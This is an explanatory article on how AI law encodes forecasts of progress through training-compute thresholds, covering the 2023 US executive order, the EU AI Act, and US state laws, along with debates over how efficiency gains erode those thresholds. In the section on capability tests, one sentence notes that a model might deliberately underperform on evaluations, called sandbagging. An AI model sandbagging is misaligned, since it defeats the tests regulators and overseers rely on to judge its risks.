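# Forecasts of AI progress in legislation and regulatory thresholds

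## What an AI law has to predict

Forecasts of AI progress enter the law mostly as numbers and dates. Lawmakers who want to regulate the most powerful AI systems have to define them in wording that stays fixed while the technology changes. An early example is Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. It required companies to report to the US government on any AI model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. No such model existed. *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023) reported an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training OpenAI's GPT-4, the most capable model then open to the public, had taken about a fifth of that amount. The gap was deliberate. In remarks that CIO Dive published, a senior official said that the limit "will not catch any system currently on the market" and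 described it as aimed at the next generation of models.

So the reporting rule for models would do very little unless a prediction came true: some company would soon put five times as much computation into a model as OpenAI had put into GPT-4, and the result would be something the government had good reason to know about. The company turned out to be xAI. Its Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26 in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). By then the order was gone. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) had revoked it on January 20. (The reporting duty extended to planned and ongoing training, so it may have had some effect before any model crossed the line.)

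### Training compute and thresholds

The unit in these rules is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one arithmetic step on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. The 2023 order also counted integer operations, so that a developer could not escape the limit by switching number formats (Federal Register, 2023). During training, a developer exposes a model to data and adjusts its parameters, the numerical values inside it, until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes.

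The order's limit of 10^26 operations is a total, but people often mistake it for a speed. CIO Dive, for example, reported it as 10^26 operations *per second*. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has traveled rather than its speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s. It can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. At that rate, a single A100 would need about ten thousand years to reach 10^26. The order also set a separate limit for computing clusters, which was a speed of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that theoretical rate would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

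A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Definitions of training compute differ. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run on broad data, because the research linking compute to performance concerns that stage. The EU AI Act's recitals and California's SB 53 also count later work such as fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to particular uses. Heim and Koessler think the finer details of measurement matter little when training compute is growing severalfold each year. That seems right for models far from the threshold, but less obviously so for those close to it.

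Most thresholds so far are fixed at a constant, such as 10^25 FLOP. A relative threshold moves with the field, such as one set at a tenth of the largest training run to date. Within a few years, the choice between them determines whom the law covers. Epoch AI's median projection from 2025 is that developers will have released 235 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, but that only 11 notable models released in that year will have used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run.

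"Frontier model" causes a similar problem. In general use it means one of the most capable models of its time, so membership changes every few months. In recent US state laws it means a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives that definition for California, and IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, gives the same number for New York. A model that meets the statutory definition still meets it after newer models have far surpassed it, while a very capable model trained with fewer operations never does. Federal officials have since used the term in another sense. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), a June 2026 executive order directs agencies to decide which models are "covered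 frontier models" with the help of a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities.

### Why compute, and how fast it grows

Legislators care about what a model can do, and they chose compute because it has tended to rise with capability. A larger model has more parameters to store patterns, and more data gives it more patterns to learn; both take more operations. Researchers have found that as developers increase model size, data and compute together, the model's error in predicting data it has not seen, called loss, falls along a fairly smooth curve. These regularities are known as scaling laws.

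The abilities that matter to regulators, such as writing working software or helping someone make a weapon, follow compute much less smoothly than loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Early models scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then performance jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying improvement is gradual. They may be right, but regulators often have to care about all-or-nothing results, since a piece of attack code either works or doesn't.

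Some models also perform worse than their training compute would predict. Grok 4, xAI's successor to Grok-3, is the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and some observers suspect that xAI lacked training methods its rivals had worked out. Grok 4 shows how loosely compute and capability can be related in two models of the same generation, which is the comparison a threshold relies on, although one disappointing model doesn't overturn a trend that has held across many.

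Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Over the whole period, that is a factor of about 10,000. Developers achieved this by running more chips in parallel, training for longer, and buying better chips, while the cost of training rose about 3.5-fold a year. Epoch's 90% interval for the annual growth rate is fourfold to sixfold, and the gap widens as growth compounds. After three years, fourfold growth gives a factor of 64 and sixfold growth a factor of 216.

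The fivefold figure is less reliable as a forecast for the next few years than as a description of the last six, for two reasons. First, some of the growth came from longer training runs, which can't keep lengthening at the same rate. Epoch AI found that run times have grown about 1.4-fold a year, supplying around a third of total scaling since 2018, and that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense. On trend, developers will reach that limit around 2027, after which growth will slow unless they add chips faster to compensate. Second, the public record is thin. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and was still the largest run in Epoch's summary a year later, by which time fivefold growth in the largest run would have produced one of about 2.5 × 10^27. Secrecy could explain the gap. Even for 2023, Epoch had compute figures for only 44 of the 70 notable base models it knew of.

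### The forecast inside the rule

An embedded forecast is a prediction about AI that a legal rule depends on, whether or not its drafters stated it. Occasionally they do. Among the findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) is one that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may be needed when they do. More often the forecast is implicit in a number. A rule with a compute threshold works as intended only if something like the following holds:

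1. Training compute grows at about the expected rate, so that the threshold begins to bind when the drafters wanted it to.
2. Training compute goes on tracking capability or risk, so that the models above the line are the ones worth regulating.
3. The number of firms above the line stays near what the drafters had in mind, and within what the regulator can handle.
4. Someone with the authority to change the number can do so before it goes stale.

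These are separate claims, and a drafter can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

The growth forecast is the easiest to check. If the largest run so far used C operations, the threshold is T, and the largest run grows by a factor of g each year, the first crossing should come after log(T/C) / log(g) years. In 2023, T/C was about 5. Epoch estimated at the time that the largest run doubled every six months, so g was 4 and the formula gives 14 months. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, the first crossing should have come around May 2024. It came about nine months later, with Grok-3 in February 2025, perhaps because GPT-4 was ahead of the trend when it appeared. The officials' looser prediction, that the next generation would probably cross the threshold, held up better than a precise date would have.

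Whether compute keeps tracking capability depends heavily on algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that efficiency gains for language models are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations to reach would take one-sixteenth as many three years later, or about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's lower threshold of 10^25. A fixed threshold can therefore come to represent a different level of capability. Improvements made after the main training run add to the problem, and Heim and Koessler cite estimates that they can raise capability by as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

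How many firms reach the threshold depends partly on the cost of compute. Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds have the advantage of tracking cost, and so spare universities and small companies. But the cost of a fixed amount of compute keeps falling. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. At that pace, the chips for a given training run cost less than a third as much after three years. Other things being equal, a threshold that only a few of the richest laboratories could afford to reach when a legislature chose it will come within reach of firms the legislature never meant to burden.

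Drafters also have to predict how fast the law will move, though they tend to treat its speed as a background condition. The 2023 order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and to update them "as needed on a regular basis", with 10^26 as a stopgap. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, also regarded his bill's number as temporary, according to KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*. The governor vetoed the bill and President Trump revoked the order before anyone had changed either number. Legislation can be slow even when it succeeds. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed it that December and signed a negotiated amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. At fivefold growth a year,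 the largest training runs would grow more than tenfold between the bill's passage and that date.

Errors in these forecasts can call for opposite changes to a threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that rising algorithmic efficiency is a reason to lower a threshold over time, because smaller training runs yield more capable models, while a growing number of less wealthy developers above the threshold is a reason to raise it. A legislator who learns only that AI has moved faster than expected therefore can't yet tell whether to raise or lower the threshold.

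### The main rules

Most of the rules below set thresholds for models, but the chip export controls set theirs for hardware. They use a measure called Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992, just over the main limit of 4,800.

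AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three enacted state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and argues that mandated transparency suits a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This design reduces how much a legislature must predict when it sets developers' duties, because a developer that must publish its own safety plan can revise the plan as its models change. It doesn't help with the law's scope, because the legislature must still specify in advance which developers have to publish plans. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), California's law has applied since January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois follow in 2027.

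| Rule | Date | Number | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | 10^25 FLOP | In force; duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Passed August 2024 | 10^26 operations | Vetoed September 2024 |
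| California SB 53 | September 2025 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025, amended March 2026 | 10^26 operations; $500 million | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | 10^26 operations; $500 million | Takes effect in 2027 |
| US AI Diffusion rule | January 2025 | 10^26 operations, for exports of model weights | Commerce Department announced its rescission in May 2025 |
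| US chip export controls | October 2022 | TPP of 4,800 | In force, with several amendments |

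## Choosing what the rule will measure

Nearly all the rules enacted so far single out models by training compute. A drafter could instead use what a model cost to train, how it scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, or how many people use it. Lawmakers have tried all three. Heim and Koessler point out that the EU AI Act includes capabilities and user numbers among its criteria for deciding which models face stricter rules. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 defense of thresholds, mentions versions of California's SB 1047 that used training cost as well as compute.

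| Measure | When a regulator can know it | Who can check it | What it assumes about the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | As an estimate before training, exactly once training ends | The developer, or a cloud provider from its usage records | More compute will go on meaning more capability |
| Training cost | As a budget before training, exactly afterwards | Auditors with access to the accounts | Dangerous models will stay expensive to train |
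| Capability tests | During training at the earliest, mostly after it | Evaluators with access to the model | Today's tests will still capture the abilities that matter |
| Number of users | After release | Whoever holds the customer records | Harm grows with reach, and slowly enough to count users first |

Compute's main advantage is that it can be estimated before training starts. By then the developer has chosen the model's size and the amount of data, and a common rule of thumb counts six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek-R1-0528, a Chinese model from May 2025, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A comment in the forum thread *How to update if pre-training is dead* gives a figure of about 3 × 10^24. Because the figure is available in advance, a law can impose duties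 that apply during training, such as protecting the model from theft. The total is also fairly easy to check, because a cloud provider knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, and can confirm it without seeing the model or its data.

A dollar limit starts out much like a compute limit, but the two diverge as chips improve. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million in chip rental, at an hourly price they call optimistic. If a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year, the recent rate that Epoch AI found, $70 million will pay for about 3.3 × 10^26 operations three years later. A dollar limit therefore keeps small firms out of scope for longer, but it also exempts increasingly large runs. It is also easier to dispute, because a company that owns its chips and one that rents them pay different amounts for the same run.

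Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about, but they are the hardest to build into a definition. Nobody can run them before the model exists, and Heim and Koessler regarded forecasts of the results as highly unreliable. Showing that a model has a dangerous ability is much easier than showing that it lacks one. Small changes in a question's wording can change the scores. A developer could choose favorable tests, and a model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

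A further weakness is that some benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, are suspected of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses benchmarks to adjust for quality in a price index for AI services. Leaving out the suspect benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it moved the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, a large shift compared with the headline fall of 0.73. Contamination would probably do little harm to a law that covered the ten highest-scoring models, but it would make a law that named a particular score much less reliable.

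User numbers have a precedent in the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. The AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users. This suits harms that grow with reach, such as biased answers. It suits weapons badly, because one user may be enough and the count comes too late. It also fails for models that anyone can download, since the developer has no way to count people running their own copies. (Recent state laws add the developer's revenue, which describes the firm and says little about the model.)

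### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk because the chain connecting them is imperfect at every link: compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Their case for measuring compute anyway depends on how the law uses the measurement.

They propose that better measures should trigger more demanding duties. A crude measure such as compute should trigger only cheap and reversible duties: telling the regulator about the model, testing it, and assessing its risks. Test results are a better measure, so they can determine whether the developer must take expensive precautions. Some precautions, such as tighter security, can start at the compute threshold, provided the developer may drop them if the model turns out to be harmless. Most AI rules wouldn't use compute at all. Bias in hiring software, for example, depends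 on how an employer uses a model, and copyright problems arise in models of every size.

Environmental regulators already use a simple measurement to decide when to investigate further. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and only then studies the site in depth. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, a developer whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk.

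If compute is only a filter, missing a dangerous model is a more serious error than flagging a harmless one. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do a round of testing, but a dangerous model below it gets no scrutiny under the rule. It is therefore a fairly weak objection to the filter that some very large models are unimpressive, and a strong one that small models could have dangerous abilities. Heim and Koessler accept that such small models could exist, but they expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, leaving regulators time to adjust.

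### Hooker's critique and the replies

Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the language model developer Cohere, thought the link was already failing. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Much of the evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best scores among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years.

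These comparisons show that a model's size is a poor guide, but they are weaker evidence against using compute than they seem. Compute depends on parameters multiplied by data, and developers often train small models on a great deal of data. A model with a twentieth of another's parameters may therefore have used far more than a twentieth of the operations. The models in each pair also came out at different times, so better methods explain part of the difference between them. Such progress still matters for a law with a fixed threshold, which has to work for models released in any year.

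Hooker also argues that no policy justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over a higher or lower number. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. The best example is the 2023 US order's separate limit of 10^23 operations for biology models. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded that limit sixfold but didn't appear to pose a notably different risk from earlier models. Developers could also easily avoid the limit by keeping biological sequences under half of their training data, because it covered only models trained "primarily" on such sequences.

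Counting training operations raises its own problems. Some models consist of many specialist parts, of which only a few work on any given input, and the rules don't specify whether to count the training of every part. Developers can also chain several models, each well below the limit, into one capable system. And the rules treat two models with the same operation count alike, even if only one has had safety training.

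Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker raises relevant challenges but misses the purpose of thresholds and describes the existing rules inaccurately. They have a point about the purpose. Much of Hooker's critique targets the use of compute as the *sole* basis for sorting models by risk, but neither the US order nor the EU law used it to decide whether a company could release a model. The objection about small models still holds, because a compute threshold used as a filter never selects those models for testing.

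A month after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, partly over its use of cost and compute, Transformer argued that without some initial threshold, regulators would have to require expensive tests of every new model, including thousands that plainly pose no danger, and that startups would suffer most. The article also argued that spending, user numbers and "demonstrated impact" track performance even less well than compute does, and that many such measures become available only after release. Hooker's preferred alternative, an index built from several measures of performance, has the same timing problem.

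Transformer based its case for a compute limit on a forecast that new dangers would probably appear first in models of unprecedented size, because the most capable language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. It suggested a limit above GPT-4's training compute and below the amount people then expected for GPT-5.

### What loosens the link

Four developments have weakened the connection between a model's training compute and what it can do.

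**Better algorithms and data.** Gains in algorithmic efficiency can come from a new network design or from cleaner data. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), suspects that data accounts for most of the gain. Developers also differ in efficiency at any one time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. A compute threshold doesn't account for these differences.

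**Distillation.** A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which often takes far less compute than training it on raw text. In an early case that Ho describes, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the larger BERT with 3% of the training compute. The usual compute count covers only the small model's own training. The EU's recitals also include the compute used to generate synthetic data, but they don't mention the training of the large model that produced it. Distillation mostly spreads existing capabilities, since someone has to train the large model first.

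In **reinforcement learning after pre-training**, the model attempts tasks, such as math problems or programming jobs, and training strengthens whatever led to success. From about September 2024, developers used it to build "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes this advance as being as large, on some benchmarks, as the arrival of the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Before reasoning models, most language models had used about a hundred times as much compute in pre-training as in everything afterwards.

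**Compute used for answering.** A model can also do better if it writes out more reasoning, or produces many answers and selects the best. Its training compute doesn't include this extra computation, and the user can decide how much of it to use. Conversely, a developer may train a small model for much longer than usual to make it cheap to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut the cost of each answer tenfold. Such a model could cross a legal threshold without being any more dangerous than a model below it.

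By August 2025, these changes had gone far enough that OpenAI's GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. No earlier GPT model had reversed the trend of rising training compute. Epoch attributes the drop to new reinforcement learning methods, which let developers cut pre-training about tenfold for the same performance. In its rough illustration, a developer spending $2 million on later training could cut pre-training from $200 million to $20 million without losing performance. OpenAI hadn't yet learned to apply the methods at GPT-4.5's scale and faced pressure from competitors, so it put its effort into a smaller model.

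Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, with much of it going to experiments. A rule that measured a company's whole development budget would have shown growth in the same year that a rule based on the final training run showed a decline.

GPT-5 wasn't an isolated case. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. Since GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, most of the best models used less than roughly 6 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold of 10^26. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more and didn't clearly outperform them. This is a serious problem for the filter, because it was missing models at the frontier, where its defenders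 expected it to work best. Epoch thought the dip in compute would be temporary and that GPT-6 would probably take more than GPT-4.5, but too little information is public to check this.

Heim and Koessler's forecasts have a mixed record. They doubted that later training would let a model skip several generations of scaling. That prediction stands, because OpenAI has usually increased compute about a hundredfold per generation, which makes a tenfold saving worth half a generation. But they also suggested that regulators might leave a margin of about one order of magnitude for such improvements, and reasoning methods used up that much almost at once. Their advice to count only pre-training compute has held up least well. They gave it partly because fine-tuning typically took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. By one estimate that Epoch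 cites, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months in 2025. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. The EU and California made the safer choice by counting later training too.

### The falling cost of a given score

All four developments show up in the price of a fixed level of performance. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The report, which Epoch AI published in September, tracks the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks in math, science and games of skill. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a 75% score on a test of PhD-level science. Reaching it cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI model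 released in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold drop, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at the average rate.

These are costs of running a model, while a threshold concerns training. They also reflect cheaper chips and pricing changes. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to isolate the contribution of algorithms by looking only at open models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. It estimated the efficiency gain from algorithms at about threefold a year, with a 90% interval of roughly 1.5 to 7.

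Zhu found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Both results can be right, because a typical buyer uses newer models that do more work on each task, while Roodman tracks the cheapest way to reach a fixed score. Roodman's measure is more relevant for a regulator worried about misuse, since someone who wants a particular dangerous ability has no reason to pay for the latest model.

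### How far a fixed capability can fall

If efficiency improves by a factor of e each year, a capability that took C operations at the start takes C / e^t after t years. For example, if efficiency triples each year, a capability that would have needed 10^26 FLOP with 2023 methods needs 10^26 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, by 2026. That is well below the American threshold and also below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

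The tripling comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months. It acknowledges leaving out improvements made after pre-training. Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put many benchmarks on a single scale, and its main method gives a gain of about sixfold a year. MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. It measured how fast the minimum compute used to reach each capability level fell, and found that the rate might be 60-fold a year.

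In the February 2026 essay, Ho's best guess is about tenfold a year once all training is included, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. This is probably the best single estimate available, because it draws on the others and allows for later training. Ho is open that it is a judgment and says it might change from day to day.

| Annual gain in efficiency | Basis | FLOP needed in 2026 for what took 10^26 in 2023 |
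|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Ho's interval | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | Epoch AI's 2024 study | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 10^23 |
| 50-fold | High end of Ho's interval | 8 × 10^20 |

The last row is hard to believe as a three-year average, because a single A100 chip at full speed would perform that many operations in about a month. Ho notes that even the tenfold rate looks odd over longer periods. Over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, it implies a millionfold gain between two models whose designs aren't that different. The estimates also rest on few data points, and models tuned to do well on benchmarks may make progress look faster than it is. But the main conclusion doesn't need a precise rate, because any gain above about 2.15-fold a year brings the capability under the EU's limit within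 three years, and nearly all of Ho's interval is above that rate.

Which developers benefit most from better algorithms is less certain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. By testing individual innovations on small models and surveying the literature for the rest, they could explain less than 100-fold. Much of the remainder appears only at larger scales. In their experiments, the Transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The experiments stop far short of modern training runs, but if the pattern continues, progress in algorithms helps large developers most, and small models gain less than the headline rates imply. However, the experiments didn't test better data or further training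 after the initial run, the sources of improvement most useful to small developers.

The rate may also be rising. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI now helps with the research. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If efficiency gains also came twice as fast, a threefold annual gain would become ninefold.

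A drafter might try to correct for this by regulating "effective compute", which multiplies training compute by the gain in efficiency. Heim and Koessler advise against it for now. The result depends on which performance test the regulator picks, it can't be known before training, and checking it requires details that developers keep secret. The spread in the table is another reason, since with 2023 as the base year, a model trained in 2026 would have an effective compute anywhere from 8 to 125,000 times its actual compute.

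### Capable models below the limit, more models above it

More models have reached fixed compute thresholds despite rising efficiency, because frontier developers have used better methods to build stronger models while also increasing compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by international experts, puts the yearly gain in efficiency at two- to sixfold, a range that includes the fivefold growth in compute.

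GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023. With efficiency tripling every year, a model of that quality takes about 7 × 10^23 FLOP three years later. Over the same period, fivefold annual growth would bring the largest run to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The EU and American limits both lie between those two figures. GPT-4 was above the EU's limit when legislators adopted it, but a developer can now match GPT-4 with less than a tenth of the compute the limit allows. More companies can also afford runs above the limit, so *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that any fixed threshold will cover more models every year.

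*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that compute at the frontier grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period studied, while shared progress in algorithms contributed a factor of 7.5. In the same data, the compute needed for modest levels of capability, below the frontier, fell by up to 8,000-fold. The effects reach ordinary hardware quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

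Whether compute is still a reasonable choice depends on the law's purpose. It remains somewhat useful for spotting a dangerous ability when it first appears. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses results from about 7,000 model versions to estimate the highest scores attainable with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six tasks, limits fitted to older models still held for newer ones, with an error below 2%. In mathematical reasoning, the attainable score kept rising. Compute is therefore still a good guide to the best a model can do, though a weaker one in mathematical reasoning, where reinforcement learning has been most effective. GPT-5 is a reason to set the compute threshold lower than the older trend would suggest.

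A fixed compute threshold can't keep an ability under control for long after it has appeared. Transformer's defense of thresholds explicitly set that problem aside. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), researchers who favor regulating compute had already warned that progress in hardware and software would erode many such rules over time. *The Closing Window* (2026), which considers how governments might restrain dangerous AI, concludes that a limit on training would have to fall as methods improve. Eventually the limit could be too low to enforce, for instance if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

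## Setting the number above existing models: the US order of 2023

A compute threshold set below the largest existing models covers some of them immediately, while one set above them all applies only to future models. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is low enough to include GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out. The Biden administration set its threshold of 10^26 above every model known at the time.

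The argument for setting the threshold above existing models is mainly that people had experience with those models. By October 2023, people had been using GPT-4 for seven months, and Transformer later treated it as known that such models couldn't design bioweapons. Nobody had comparable experience with a model trained on five times as much compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that smaller general-purpose models hadn't posed extreme risks, and that a lower threshold would create more work for both regulators and developers.

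In July 2023, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a Senate committee that, on a straightforward extrapolation, AI could greatly speed up bioweapons work within two or three years. In *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a set of notes by staff at the Center for a New American Security, Bill Drexel took the order as a sign that the government was treating this threat seriously. If training compute grew fast enough to pass 10^26 operations in 2024, the government would have had a year or two of reports before AI gained the ability Amodei feared. The order's reporting section doesn't give this reasoning, so the timing may be a coincidence.

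### The three triggers

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly applicable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defense.

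A company can't apply the last part of that definition to a model it hasn't trained yet. Until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, the order therefore used three numbers:

- more than 10^26 operations, for any model;
- more than 10^23 operations, for a model trained primarily on biological sequence data;
- a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, for a computing cluster in a single data center with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second.

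Developers had to report their training plans, their security measures, who held the model's parameters, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. Cluster owners had to report the location and total computing power of their machines. Companies didn't need approval to release anything, and Paul Scharre, also of CNAS, noted that the order left open what would happen if the government found a company's safety measures inadequate.

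A cluster at the order's reporting limit, running at full theoretical speed, would reach the model limit of 10^26 operations in 11.6 days. Real training is slower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. The run would take about 29 days at 40% of theoretical speed and about 39 days at 30%, which Tim Fist of CNAS called typical. Fist estimated that such a cluster would need around 50,000 of the best chips of 2023 and would have about three times the capacity OpenAI had probably used for GPT-4. The model limit was five times GPT-4's compute, so the cluster limit was closer to existing practice, and a developer building up to its first reportable model would probably have had to report its hardware first.

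A cluster with a third of the limit's capacity, roughly what Fist thought GPT-4 had used, could also reach 10^26 operations, in about 87 days at 40% use. This made no difference to American developers, because the limit for models applied regardless of hardware speed. It did matter for foreign customers of American cloud companies. The order directed Commerce to propose a rule requiring cloud companies to report foreigners training large models, but its interim test covered a model only if the run both exceeded 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster at the cluster limit. Fist pointed out that a foreign developer could avoid a report by training for longer on a smaller cluster. Training would then take about three months instead of one, which is a weak deterrent. When Commerce proposed the cloud rule in January 2024, it did not set the number.

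### What officials expected, and when

Section 4.2 doesn't explain the choice of 10^26. The best evidence of the intention comes from unnamed officials at a press briefing, including the remark that CIO Dive published. Scharre, who attended a briefing, gave Time much the same account of an official's remark. Commerce came closest to an official statement in print ten months later, when it wrote that the limit "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". It was prudent to include "virtually" because companies had largely stopped publishing their training compute.

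Journalists made similar forecasts. *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, published in Understanding AI, predicted that the rules would cover the next generation of models from OpenAI and its competitors. Scientific American predicted the same for the next version of GPT.

None of them gave a date, but the growth rates in circulation imply one. Besides Epoch AI's doubling every six months, there was a rate of up to fivefold a year, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites, and a slower one in Scharre's notes, a doubling about every ten months. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, they give these dates:

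| Assumed growth | Time needed for a fivefold increase | Expected first crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | 12 months | March 2024 |
| 4-fold a year (doubling every 6 months) | 14 months | May 2024 |
| 2.3-fold a year (doubling every 10 months) | 23 months | February 2025 |

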